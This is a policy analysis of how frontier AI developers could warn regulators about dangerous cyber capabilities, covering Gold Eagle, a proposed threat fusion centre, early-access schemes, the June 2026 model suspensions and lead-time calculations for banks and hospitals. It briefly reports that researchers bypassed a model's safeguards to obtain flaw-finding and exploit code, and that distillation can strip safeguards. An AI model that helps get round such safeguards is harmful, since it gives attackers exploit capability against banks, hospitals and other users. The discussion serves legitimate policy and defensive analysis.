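A central office adds a step between the developer and the regulator when there is little time to spare. Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes of a flaw's discovery, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The article is about Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, which receives reports through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, said the university's team had too few analysts for the job. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or even months for human review.

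O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a coordinator for capabilities would receive at most 1,000 reports a year, far fewer than the tens of thousands of suspected flaws that Anthropic alone has found. The greater danger is that officials read a report promptly but delay passing it on, as may have happened with Mythos before the bank meeting. O'Brien and colleagues propose deadlines for developers but none for the coordinator. Congress could add one, much as Representative Moran's bill sets a deadline for the Commerce Department to alert lawmakers.

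A single store of warnings would also attract spies. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris objects to collecting unpatched flaws in one place for the same reason: "Why hack a thousand organizations when you can hit one bug jackpot?" *US Treasury’s FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November 2026 FinCEN took some systems offline after a cyber incident and extended filing deadlines. An extension may be good enough for routine filings, but it would be useless for a warning about a model due out within days.

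The objection is weaker for capability reports than for lists of flaws, because a report that a model can break into payment software does not include the method. A hostile state could still learn from it which company's model to steal. Sending the report directly to ten regulators would not solve this problem, because it could then be stolen from any of them, and some are poorly defended. An outage at the central office is easier to guard against. O'Brien and colleagues describe central reporting as "a floor (rather than a ceiling)", so a developer could still call a regulator directly if the office's systems were down.

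The most important objection for sector regulators is that central staff may not recognise what matters to them. Moussouris argues that a clearinghouse cannot set one order for installing patches that is always right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. The same is true of sorting warnings about models. For example, a model might be able to empty accounts at small banks that share one payment processor. Staff who measure severity in deaths might mark the report "track", while a banking supervisor would mark it "act".

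O'Brien and colleagues partly answer this by centralising only the intake of reports. They leave the response to many agencies because it takes knowledge of each sector. But the coordinator would pass on only the reports it found noteworthy, and an agency can't apply its knowledge to a report it never receives. It would be safer to send at least a summary of every report to a fixed list of regulators, and to sort them only to set priorities. Even at 1,000 reports a year, a regulator would receive about 20 a week.

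Some critics reject government clearinghouses altogether. The Internet Governance Project, in *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), warns of groupthink among security officials and of companies capturing the process. It prefers decentralised disclosure led by the industry, modelled on Project Glasswing. Glasswing quickly got a powerful tool to major software suppliers, but it is a poor substitute for a system of warnings because its published terms did not require anyone to tell a regulator.

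### The AI threat fusion centre

A later proposal, Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), calls for a more secretive central office, an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where companies and intelligence agencies would share classified information. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wrote after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June and then allowed them back. She called the process a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

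Hersman's centre would pass information both ways between companies and the government, whereas in O'Brien and colleagues' plan it flows mainly from companies to the government. A company would report what its model can do and which users seem to be seeking help with weapons, but it would not hand over logs that identify users. Intelligence analysts would tell the company how real groups try to obtain such weapons, to help it design better tests and safeguards. The centre would start with biological risks, because cyber defenders already have channels for sharing information. Companies would help govern the centre and could lend it staff.

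Hersman also wants firewalls to stop officials from using shared information to punish companies, and legal protection for companies that report in good faith. These measures would ease the main worry about housing the coordinator with an export-control agency. The firewalls need not stop sector regulators from receiving the information, since a banking supervisor who tells banks to install patches faster is not punishing the AI developer. But the rule's drafters would have to make that clear, or cautious officials might withhold the information from regulators entirely.

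Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Clearing people to see classified material is slow, and Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small. Few hospital or water regulators would be in it. She proposes "tear lines", which are less secret versions of reports that officials can share more widely. A banking supervisor does not need the intelligence behind a warning, so a tear-line version would often be enough, provided somebody is assigned to write and send it. Hersman advises filling gaps before centralising everything. Her centre would therefore suit the most sensitive biological and nuclear findings, and an office with lower secrecy requirements could handle the rest.

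### How close is Gold Eagle?

The United States now has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, that is much like O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator but handles different information. The White House (2026) launched it in July and said it was already collecting and ranking vulnerabilities from many industries. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA.

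| | O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of reports | What a model can do | Flaws in software |
| Reporting | Compulsory for the largest developers, voluntary for others | Voluntary |
| Intake | A new federal office | Carnegie Mellon's existing platform |
| Main recipients | Working groups of agencies and companies | Software makers and infrastructure operators |
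| Sector regulators | Reached through the working groups | No stated role |

Both collect reports in one place, sort them and pass them to people who can act. Kraprayoon and colleagues even named Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs the intake platform, as a possible host if no government office took the role. But the government handles information about model capabilities separately, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out. The executive order does not direct anyone to send findings from the voluntary testing framework to Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse could therefore receive reports of hundreds of flaws found by a new model and not learn that the model was about to go on sale.

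Gold Eagle is still useful evidence about how a central office might work. It missed the order's 30-day deadline by almost two weeks, and CyberScoop's *Found fast, fixed slow* warned that it could become a committee that finds more problems than it solves. By July, the Linux Foundation, the security firm Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had also started separate projects to coordinate the handling of the many flaws being found. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, told Cybersecurity Dive that every discovery would need a flowchart showing "who you tell in what order". A central office helps only if everyone reports to it, which is an argument for making capability reports compulsory.

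The choice of the Treasury has drawn the most criticism. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, and one commentator told ClearanceJobs that the administration seemed to see the problem mainly as a risk to the economy (*White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cyber Initiative to Counter Emerging Threats*, 2026). Moussouris objected that coordinating vulnerabilities is not the Treasury's job and that it lacks the necessary relationships with researchers, who have trusted Carnegie Mellon's team for decades. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given the role. Trust is also fragile among banks. A lawyer quoted by Pape in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) warned that reporting flaws could expose them to regulators or lawsuits.

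The Treasury's role has an advantage for finance, at least, because the Treasury already works with the bank regulators. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) expects future guidance from those regulators to mention Gold Eagle. If developers' test results went there too, a warning could reach banking supervisors through people they know. Health, energy and water regulators have no comparable link to the Treasury, so they would depend on CISA or on a rule naming them as recipients.

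## The case against a legal duty

Direct notice and a central office both depend on a law that forces developers to report. Most opponents of such a law accept that models like Mythos Preview are dangerous, but some would rather have companies give defenders the model itself, which they can do without a statute. Others want banks, hospitals and utilities to prepare for every capable model, including those whose developers will never warn anybody. Many also fear that a government entitled to hear about releases will soon expect to approve them, and the events of June 2026 gave them reason to.

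### Access instead of notice

Unlike a notice, early access lets defenders use the model. Meserole told Congress in June that one of the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks was to "ensure that defenders can leverage advanced cyber capabilities first". Defenders could use the models to write and test patches, identify real threats among large numbers of security alerts, and rewrite old software in safer programming languages.

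The cable company Comcast is an example of a large operator that benefited from access. RSA Conference's *Rethinking Cyber Risk in the Age of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Comcast's security teams tested several frontier models on more than 225 million lines of code, and that membership of Project Glasswing sped up the work.

Meserole also thinks the channels for warnings mostly exist already. Many developers voluntarily share information with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The six member companies of his Frontier Model Forum have agreed to tell one another about threats and worrying capabilities, and most infrastructure sectors have bodies for sharing information about cyber threats. He says building on these relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". Meserole avoided recommending particular laws, so his testimony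 supports the voluntary approach without ruling out a duty. His argument is stronger for companies already in these networks than for a regulator outside them.

BSA, the software industry's trade association, makes a fuller case in *Cybersecurity Professionals First*. It proposes a voluntary partnership between government, industry and security experts to decide which models need a phased release and who gets them early, so that "the most capable defenders obtain access to the most powerful tools first". The partnership would drop a model from the scheme once similar ones were widely available. That would be harder under a statute, because a threshold written into law stays there until the law is amended.

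### Fair rules for early access

Under a voluntary programme, the developer chooses who benefits. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* described selective access as "a new power center in cybersecurity", with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the best tools. A paper published by Aspen Digital argues that no company should make that decision alone. It identifies three dangers in private, case-by-case choices:

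- Whole sectors may go unprotected, because no developer knows all the specialised systems that power grids, telephone networks and banks run on.
- Companies left out may lose business to rivals with access, and may suspect that connections mattered more than risk.
- Developers may release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them.

The paper therefore sets out five questions that a public process should answer. BSA's proposal covers similar ground, but its answers differ in places.

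| Question | Aspen Digital | BSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose disruption would harm security, the economy or public safety, or whose technology is likely to yield useful findings | Organisations that score well on stewardship, capability and impact, including those in like-minded countries |
| What do participants owe? | Secure handling, structured testing, prompt sharing of lessons, coordination with peers | A record of responsible conduct and confidence that they can prevent unintended access |
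| In what order do they get access? | In phases, so that repairs can begin before the capability spreads | In phases, with clear information about how long the early stage will last |
| Who coordinates? | Existing bodies, such as the lead agencies for each sector and the industry councils they work with | A new voluntary partnership |
| Who sets the rules? | Left open, but the rules should cover terms of use, misuse and penalties | The partnership, which would explain its criteria and any refusal |

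Aspen Digital's paper argues that none of this would "require heavy regulation or new licensing regimes". Its model is vulnerability disclosure, which began as a voluntary practice when Carnegie Mellon University set up a coordinating team in the late 1980s. The practice led to international standards and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. This precedent is encouraging, but it developed slowly. The international standard on disclosure that the paper cites first appeared in 2014, roughly 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon team started work.

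Four Comcast employees wrote the paper, and its criteria would favour large infrastructure companies like Comcast. Smaller organisations had less reason to welcome early access as it worked in the spring. ICBA, the American community bankers' association, described Project Glasswing as a group of "large corporations". It lobbied the project's members on behalf of small banks and formed an AI task force and advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states. According to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*, community bankers worried about protecting themselves while the big banks had an early look at Mythos. They welcomed the June executive order's offer of help in getting such tools. The headline of Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* suggests that hospitals had the same complaint.

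BSA's criteria for access to the model might exclude small organisations. One is whether an applicant has the "scale, resources, governance, and operational maturity" to use the model well, and a rural hospital with two people in its IT department probably doesn't. BSA says the partnership should look for ways to remove barriers such as cost, and that most organisations will benefit indirectly through the security products they already buy. Such indirect benefits are plausible for software that many customers share, but less helpful for a water company running equipment that its supplier no longer supports.

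Copying a notice to another recipient costs almost nothing, whereas access is expensive and takes skill to use. The access argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on notice alone, but it isn't a reason for a developer that is already briefing dozens of partners to leave out the banking supervisor.

### Preparing for every model

One argument for relying on sector defences is that some developers would never give notice. Criminals can use any available model, including capable ones from companies outside the reach of American law. Meserole warned about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one without permission. The copy can acquire much of the original's ability without its safeguards, and the company may then publish the weights. A bank that has repaired its systems is better protected wherever the attacker's model came from,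 and whether or not anyone sent a warning.

On this view, the money and political effort should go into patching and resilience. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for a fast cross-sector effort to fix the most important flaws that frontier models have revealed. It warns that defenders who keep working at human speed will lose to attackers who don't. Robert Eardley, chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland, told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals may face "nightly code change cycles" and will need fully automated testing to keep up. This is a large change for hospitals, which have to check every update against equipment that keeps patients alive.

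The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that "testing and threat sharing alone will not head off a cybersecurity catastrophe" and puts more weight on rebuilding the agencies that lost their experts. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made a similar argument in a June letter urging the Treasury secretary to strengthen the financial sector's defences. The committee's *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector* (2026) says deregulation was leaving the system "dangerously exposed".

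Warren's letter also shows a drawback of this approach. Sparing AI developers a new duty means asking more of banks, hospitals and their supervisors, and the organisations with the weakest defences are usually those with the least money. General preparation also gives a hospital no reason to postpone its other projects this month rather than next year, though a dated warning might. But the argument is right that a warning is worth little to a sector that can't act on it, and a legislature that can fund either warnings or better defences, but not both, should probably choose better defences.

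### How notice could become permission

A month before the executive order, Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, gave one of the clearest statements of the fear that a duty to notify could become a requirement to get permission. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) traces how China came to control AI releases. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it required public generative AI services to register and pass a security assessment before deployment. Regulators then started withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology, "effectively turning the registration process into a licensing regime".

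Loesel expects the same pressures in Washington. A developer earns nothing from a model it can't yet sell, so an official who can delay the release can extract concessions. An administration might begin by asking for proof that the model won't help build cyber weapons, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel would rather have companies share models with CAISI voluntarily a few weeks before release.

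The Chinese example is weaker than it looks because the 2023 rules already required an assessment before deployment, which made them close to a licence from the start. A law that only requires notice can work differently. In the EU, for example, providers must notify the Commission about very large models but do not need a favourable reply before release. Loesel's point about leverage is stronger, and American evidence to test it emerged within weeks.

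### June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout approved of the order's voluntary approach but warned that the review could still become a gatekeeping system that favoured established companies.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a few Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own teams had already spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

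At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result,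 but it also said that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were extremely strong.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day with a preview for around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

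Also on 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. 9to5Mac reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

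### Was it licensing?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the Trump administration's arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described it as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion as Ball in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It worried that a president could secretly favour a political ally or a company in which his family had invested.

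*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied in July that the White House approves private companies' releases. It also cites two unnamed sources who said the administration would decide who got early access to future models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own restriction as voluntary. The Center for American Progress replies that OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's product off the market.

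"Licensing" describes Anthropic's case almost literally, since for almost three weeks the company needed a licence to offer the models to foreigners. OpenAI's case is harder to classify. It could legally refuse, but the Brennan Center points out that developers who go ahead without government approval know they may face legal and financial retaliation.

No notification duty existed in either case, so neither shows such a duty turning into a licence. The government learned of the Fable 5 problem through Amazon's research and acted under export control powers it already had. Anthropic would have been just as exposed to those powers if Congress had rejected every early warning bill. Its promise to report malicious activity came afterwards, as one of the conditions for getting its models back.

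The GPT-5.6 launch is better evidence for Loesel's side. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and the officials asked the company to hold back. One could fairly conclude that notifying the government invites interference. But OpenAI gave notice voluntarily, so the episode counts equally against the voluntary testing that Loesel prefers. Anthropic's cooperation before its own launch didn't protect it either.

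The voluntary system may leave developers with less protection than a law would. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the executive order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, which might suit large, well-connected companies. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to come with public disclosure and court review.

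A duty to warn could include similar protections. Congress could bar officials from restricting a model merely because its developer had filed a notice, and could direct notices to regulators with no power over AI releases, such as the Federal Reserve. But a statute can't stop the White House from pressuring a developer informally, and more notices would create more occasions for it to do so. The fear that a duty to warn would become a requirement to get permission is therefore a reason to draft the duty carefully and to limit who receives the information.

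### Delay

Time matters commercially as well as politically. Ball argues, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that developers recover much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window." Delay can also hurt defenders. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that government control of access keeps the best tools from the people who protect networks.

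How much a duty to warn would delay a release depends on when the waiting period starts. GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in restricted preview before the government cleared it, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. A law that made developers wait 30 days after finishing a model would delay them longer than either episode did. If the notice were due when a test revealed the capability, the waiting period could overlap with work the company had to do anyway. Anthropic spent the month before Fable's launch strengthening its safeguards, so a warning at the start of that month might not have delayed the launch.

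### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer could argue that a duty to describe its model's dangers forces it to make damaging statements about its own product. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) gives this argument some support. In that case, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and other disputed kinds of content.

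Courts are more tolerant when a government requires factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements. The safest duty would therefore require companies to report only factual test results, such as a model completing a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. A company might reasonably resent having to judge whether the model poses a "catastrophic risk" to banking. Confidentiality should also help, because a private report to a regulator resembles the incident reports that banks and pipeline operators already file, but the duty could still be challenged.

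A compulsory waiting period could also conflict with the First Amendment, especially when a developer wants to publish its model's weights. If weights count as speech, the government would be delaying publication, which American courts allow only in narrow circumstances. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system anyway. Those protections usually include clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge. A duty to give notice without waiting would largely avoid the problem.

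### Small developers and foreign models

A start-up might have to hire someone to write a report that a large company's legal department could handle. A law can exempt most start-ups through a revenue threshold like California's, but the exemption could also cover a small laboratory that builds a dangerous biological design tool, which doesn't take much money or computing power. A one-page form for such developers would be a reasonable compromise. Secret rules, like the White House's unpublished framework, are arguably worse for small developers than a published statute.

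The most difficult objection to answer concerns foreign models. An American law could reach a foreign developer that sells in the United States, but it would have little power over one that only posts its weights online. By the time an American regulator heard about such a model, attackers could have downloaded it. Kimi K2.7's performance on the flaws in the Amazon report shows that this is already a practical problem for simpler tasks.

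A domestic duty would still be useful as long as American developers were ahead. A bank supervisor warned about their newest model would also learn roughly what to expect from later foreign models, particularly if some were distilled copies of American ones. If a foreign developer took the lead and published its model's weights without notice, the sectors would lose that early warning and have only the defences they had already built.

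## What regulators and firms could do with advance notice

A warning about a model is useful only if the people who receive it can prepare before attackers get the same capability. Whether they can depends on the sector. Sceptics doubt that there is enough time, since a bank may take weeks to repair a vulnerable program and a hospital may keep a scanner with outdated software for another decade. A simple calculation helps to show why sectors differ.

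### Calculating the lead time

The lead time between a warning and the moment hostile users get the capability has up to three parts:

*Lead time = notice before the first release + length of any restricted release + remaining delay before hostile users get the capability*

The remaining delay is easy to overstate because rivals start catching up during the restricted release. If they need five months to match a model and its restricted release lasts two, only three months of delay remain. No delay remains if the developer then publishes the model's weights, or if users of the general release can easily bypass its safeguards.

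Defenders have to do several jobs between the notice and the model's release. A notice that a model can break into payment software does not identify the flaws it would use, so somebody has to find them, probably using the model itself. The software's maker then writes a patch, and each bank tests it against its own systems before installing it. If the AI developer gives nobody access to the model, the search for flaws may not start.

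### How quickly other models catch up

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus.

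Mythos Preview was harder to match. Epoch AI, a research group, placed it about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of cyber tests. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 finished the simulated corporate attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview in April. Another test used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of exploit, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

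Even so, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 solved some of a set of long, difficult cyber tasks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models had begun solving some of them in early 2026, a few months before Kimi K3. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

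Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer still, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judged that it had crossed the Mythos threshold. Its weights were public by about mid-September, roughly five months after the Mythos launch. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a slightly longer delay for the same model. Anthropic had predicted in June that other companies would need six to twelve months, but if Lambert is right, Z.ai needed only about three.

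In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already made restricting Mythos pointless. Kimi K3's results a month later suggest that the argument was premature, but only by a few months.

The best closed models also keep improving while regulators prepare. AISI tracks the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November was eight months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which tested its tasks with ten security professionals.

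Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat AISI's trend by a wide margin. The exact rate is uncertain, partly because only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more. But at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 7% in 14 days, 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90 days. A regulator with 90 days' notice would therefore need fresh test results before the release. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 2 December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

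### A worked example for banks

Suppose the developer in the banking example sends its warning together with the flaws its model has found. Officials and banks take 15 days to assess it, which is how long Britain's financial resilience group took to meet after the Mythos launch. The software's maker takes another 14 days to write a patch, Anthropic's average for a serious flaw. The banks can start testing the patch 29 days after the warning.

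The table shows how many days they then have before attackers get the capability, counting a month as 30 days. The two right-hand columns assume that safeguards or a restricted release prevent attackers from using the original model until others catch up. The four and seven months are AISI's figures for open-weight models.

| Notice before release | Developer publishes the weights | Others catch up four months after release | Others catch up seven months after release |
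|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 days too late | 91 days | 181 days |
| 14 days | 15 days too late | 105 days | 195 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 121 days | 211 days |
| 90 days | 61 days | 181 days | 271 days |

Notice matters most when the developer is about to publish the weights. Fourteen days would be too short for a patch, and 30 days would leave the banks one day to test and install it. Ninety days would give them two months. If attackers instead have to wait four months for a comparable model, the banks would have 91 days to test and install the patch even without notice, provided somebody tells them on release day. Thirty days' notice would still be useful, but it would add only a quarter to the time before attackers have such a model.

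The example is optimistic because it follows a single flaw, while Mythos Preview found thousands. US officials had four weeks' warning of its launch, and GLM-5.3 appeared five months after it. Defenders therefore had roughly six months, which was still too short to patch most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

The calculation may be too pessimistic in another way, because an attacker with a capable model still has to carry out the attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it, but Lambert points out that finding such an exploit is only one step in an attack. Lambert argues that a leak of Mythos in April would have increased cyber incidents without causing a disaster, but admits to being nervous about that judgement.

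People are nervous because of a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and attacks in October, which they called "Black October". *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) lists a decade-old flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, among that month's incidents, so years of use don't guarantee that software is safe.

### Banks and their suppliers

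Banking supervisors can question firms, inspect them and make them fix weaknesses, and they have become more active since the spring. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and whether they could control those agents. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months.

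Anand and colleagues reported that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack banks in South Korea.

With a warning, supervisors could ask a bank whether it runs the software the new model has broken into and by what date it will have installed the patch, rather than whether it patches quickly in general.

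But patching in a hurry is risky. After its members met on 1 June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) warned that patching efforts "may add to problems if rushed or poorly executed". A bank's systems depend on one another, so a change to one can stop another from working. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, including machines in banks, hospitals and airports. If every bank installed the same faulty patch on the same night, it could halt payments as effectively as an attack.

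With a longer notice period, supervisors could ask a few banks to install a patch first and the others to follow once it had run safely for several days, so that a faulty patch would not disrupt all of them at once. Ninety days' notice would probably leave enough time for this, but 14 days would not.

The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, used his August letter to the G20 to ask firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several institutions or at suppliers they share. Those suppliers can be well outside a financial supervisor's control. For example, TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) reports that Oracle issued a critical update in November for its Java software, which airlines and hospitals also use, after AI found security flaws in it. A supervisor can make banks install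 Oracle's patch, but Oracle has to write it first, so suppliers need the warning at least as early as supervisors do.

Regulation Tomorrow reports that Bailey also wanted banks to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines. The Record compares this with a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial firms' hard drives and restoring the systems could take years. No notice period would be long enough for a bank to build this recovery capacity from nothing, but in two weeks it could check that it has recent backups an attacker can't reach.

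Other quick measures also need no new code. In May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury asked firms to use access controls and network security to limit what an attacker could reach. Within days, a bank could remove unnecessary administrator accounts, disconnect unneeded systems, and assign more staff to monitor for attacks. These measures make the flaw harder to exploit, though they do not repair it, and they also work against flaws nobody has found yet.

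### Whether supervisors could understand a warning

A notice that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts is useful only if the regulator has staff who can judge how serious that is. The best evidence on financial regulators' technical capacity comes from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), for which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities, 352 financial firms and 146 AI suppliers between October 2025 and January 2026.

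| | Financial authorities | Financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced use of AI across the organisation | 20% | 40% |
| Using or piloting AI agents | About 28% | 52% |

The authorities' figure for agents comes from the Cambridge study, as cited by S&P Global. S&P Global thinks only a handful of supervisors are testing agents, and only for low-risk tasks, so the real difference may be larger.

A supervisor can order banks to install a patch without using any AI itself, so its own use of AI is only a rough guide to how well it would handle a warning. Whether it collects data on AI at the firms it supervises is a better guide. In the survey, only 24% of authorities collected data on how far firms had adopted AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. For AI-related cyber risks and defences, 13% collected data and 44% had no plans to. Yet 59% of the authorities counted cyber and operational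 resilience among the top risks of AI in finance. Many supervisors would therefore be warned of a danger they take seriously without knowing which of their banks had prepared for it.

Of the authorities, 48% cited a lack of AI training and 47% cited a shortage of talent as obstacles to using AI themselves. About a fifth were using or piloting AI to supervise cyber resilience, and only 3% had fully deployed it.

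The survey is limited because participation was voluntary and the authorities assessed themselves. Only two of the 130 were in North America, so the results reveal little about the Federal Reserve. The answers also predate Mythos Preview, and some authorities have probably started collecting more data since. British supervisors can ask AISI for help with test results, if it is free to share what it knows.

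No survey of this size appears to cover health or energy regulators, and the evidence about them is patchy. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant that reads and summarises documents, but this doesn't show that the agency could interpret a cyber evaluation. CISA, which supports both sectors, has the expertise to do so but is short of staff.

### Hospitals and medical devices

A hospital with enough IT staff can patch its office computers much as a bank does, because they run much the same software. Its scanners, infusion pumps and patient monitors are harder to patch. Hospitals keep expensive machines for many years, often after the maker has stopped supporting the software inside. Staff usually cannot install an ordinary operating system update on these devices until the maker confirms that they still work safely with it.

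FDA guidance from 2016 allows American device makers to move fairly quickly. A maker usually needs no new approval for a change that only strengthens a device's security. The guidance encourages makers that learn of a serious, uncontrolled risk to tell customers within 30 days and distribute a fix within 60. If officials spent 15 days assessing a developer's warning, as in the banking example, and the maker then took the full 60, hospitals would receive the fix on day 75. If the developer published the weights after 30 days' notice, the fix would arrive 45 days too late. With 90 days' notice, hospitals would have 15 days to install it on every affected device without interrupting treatment.

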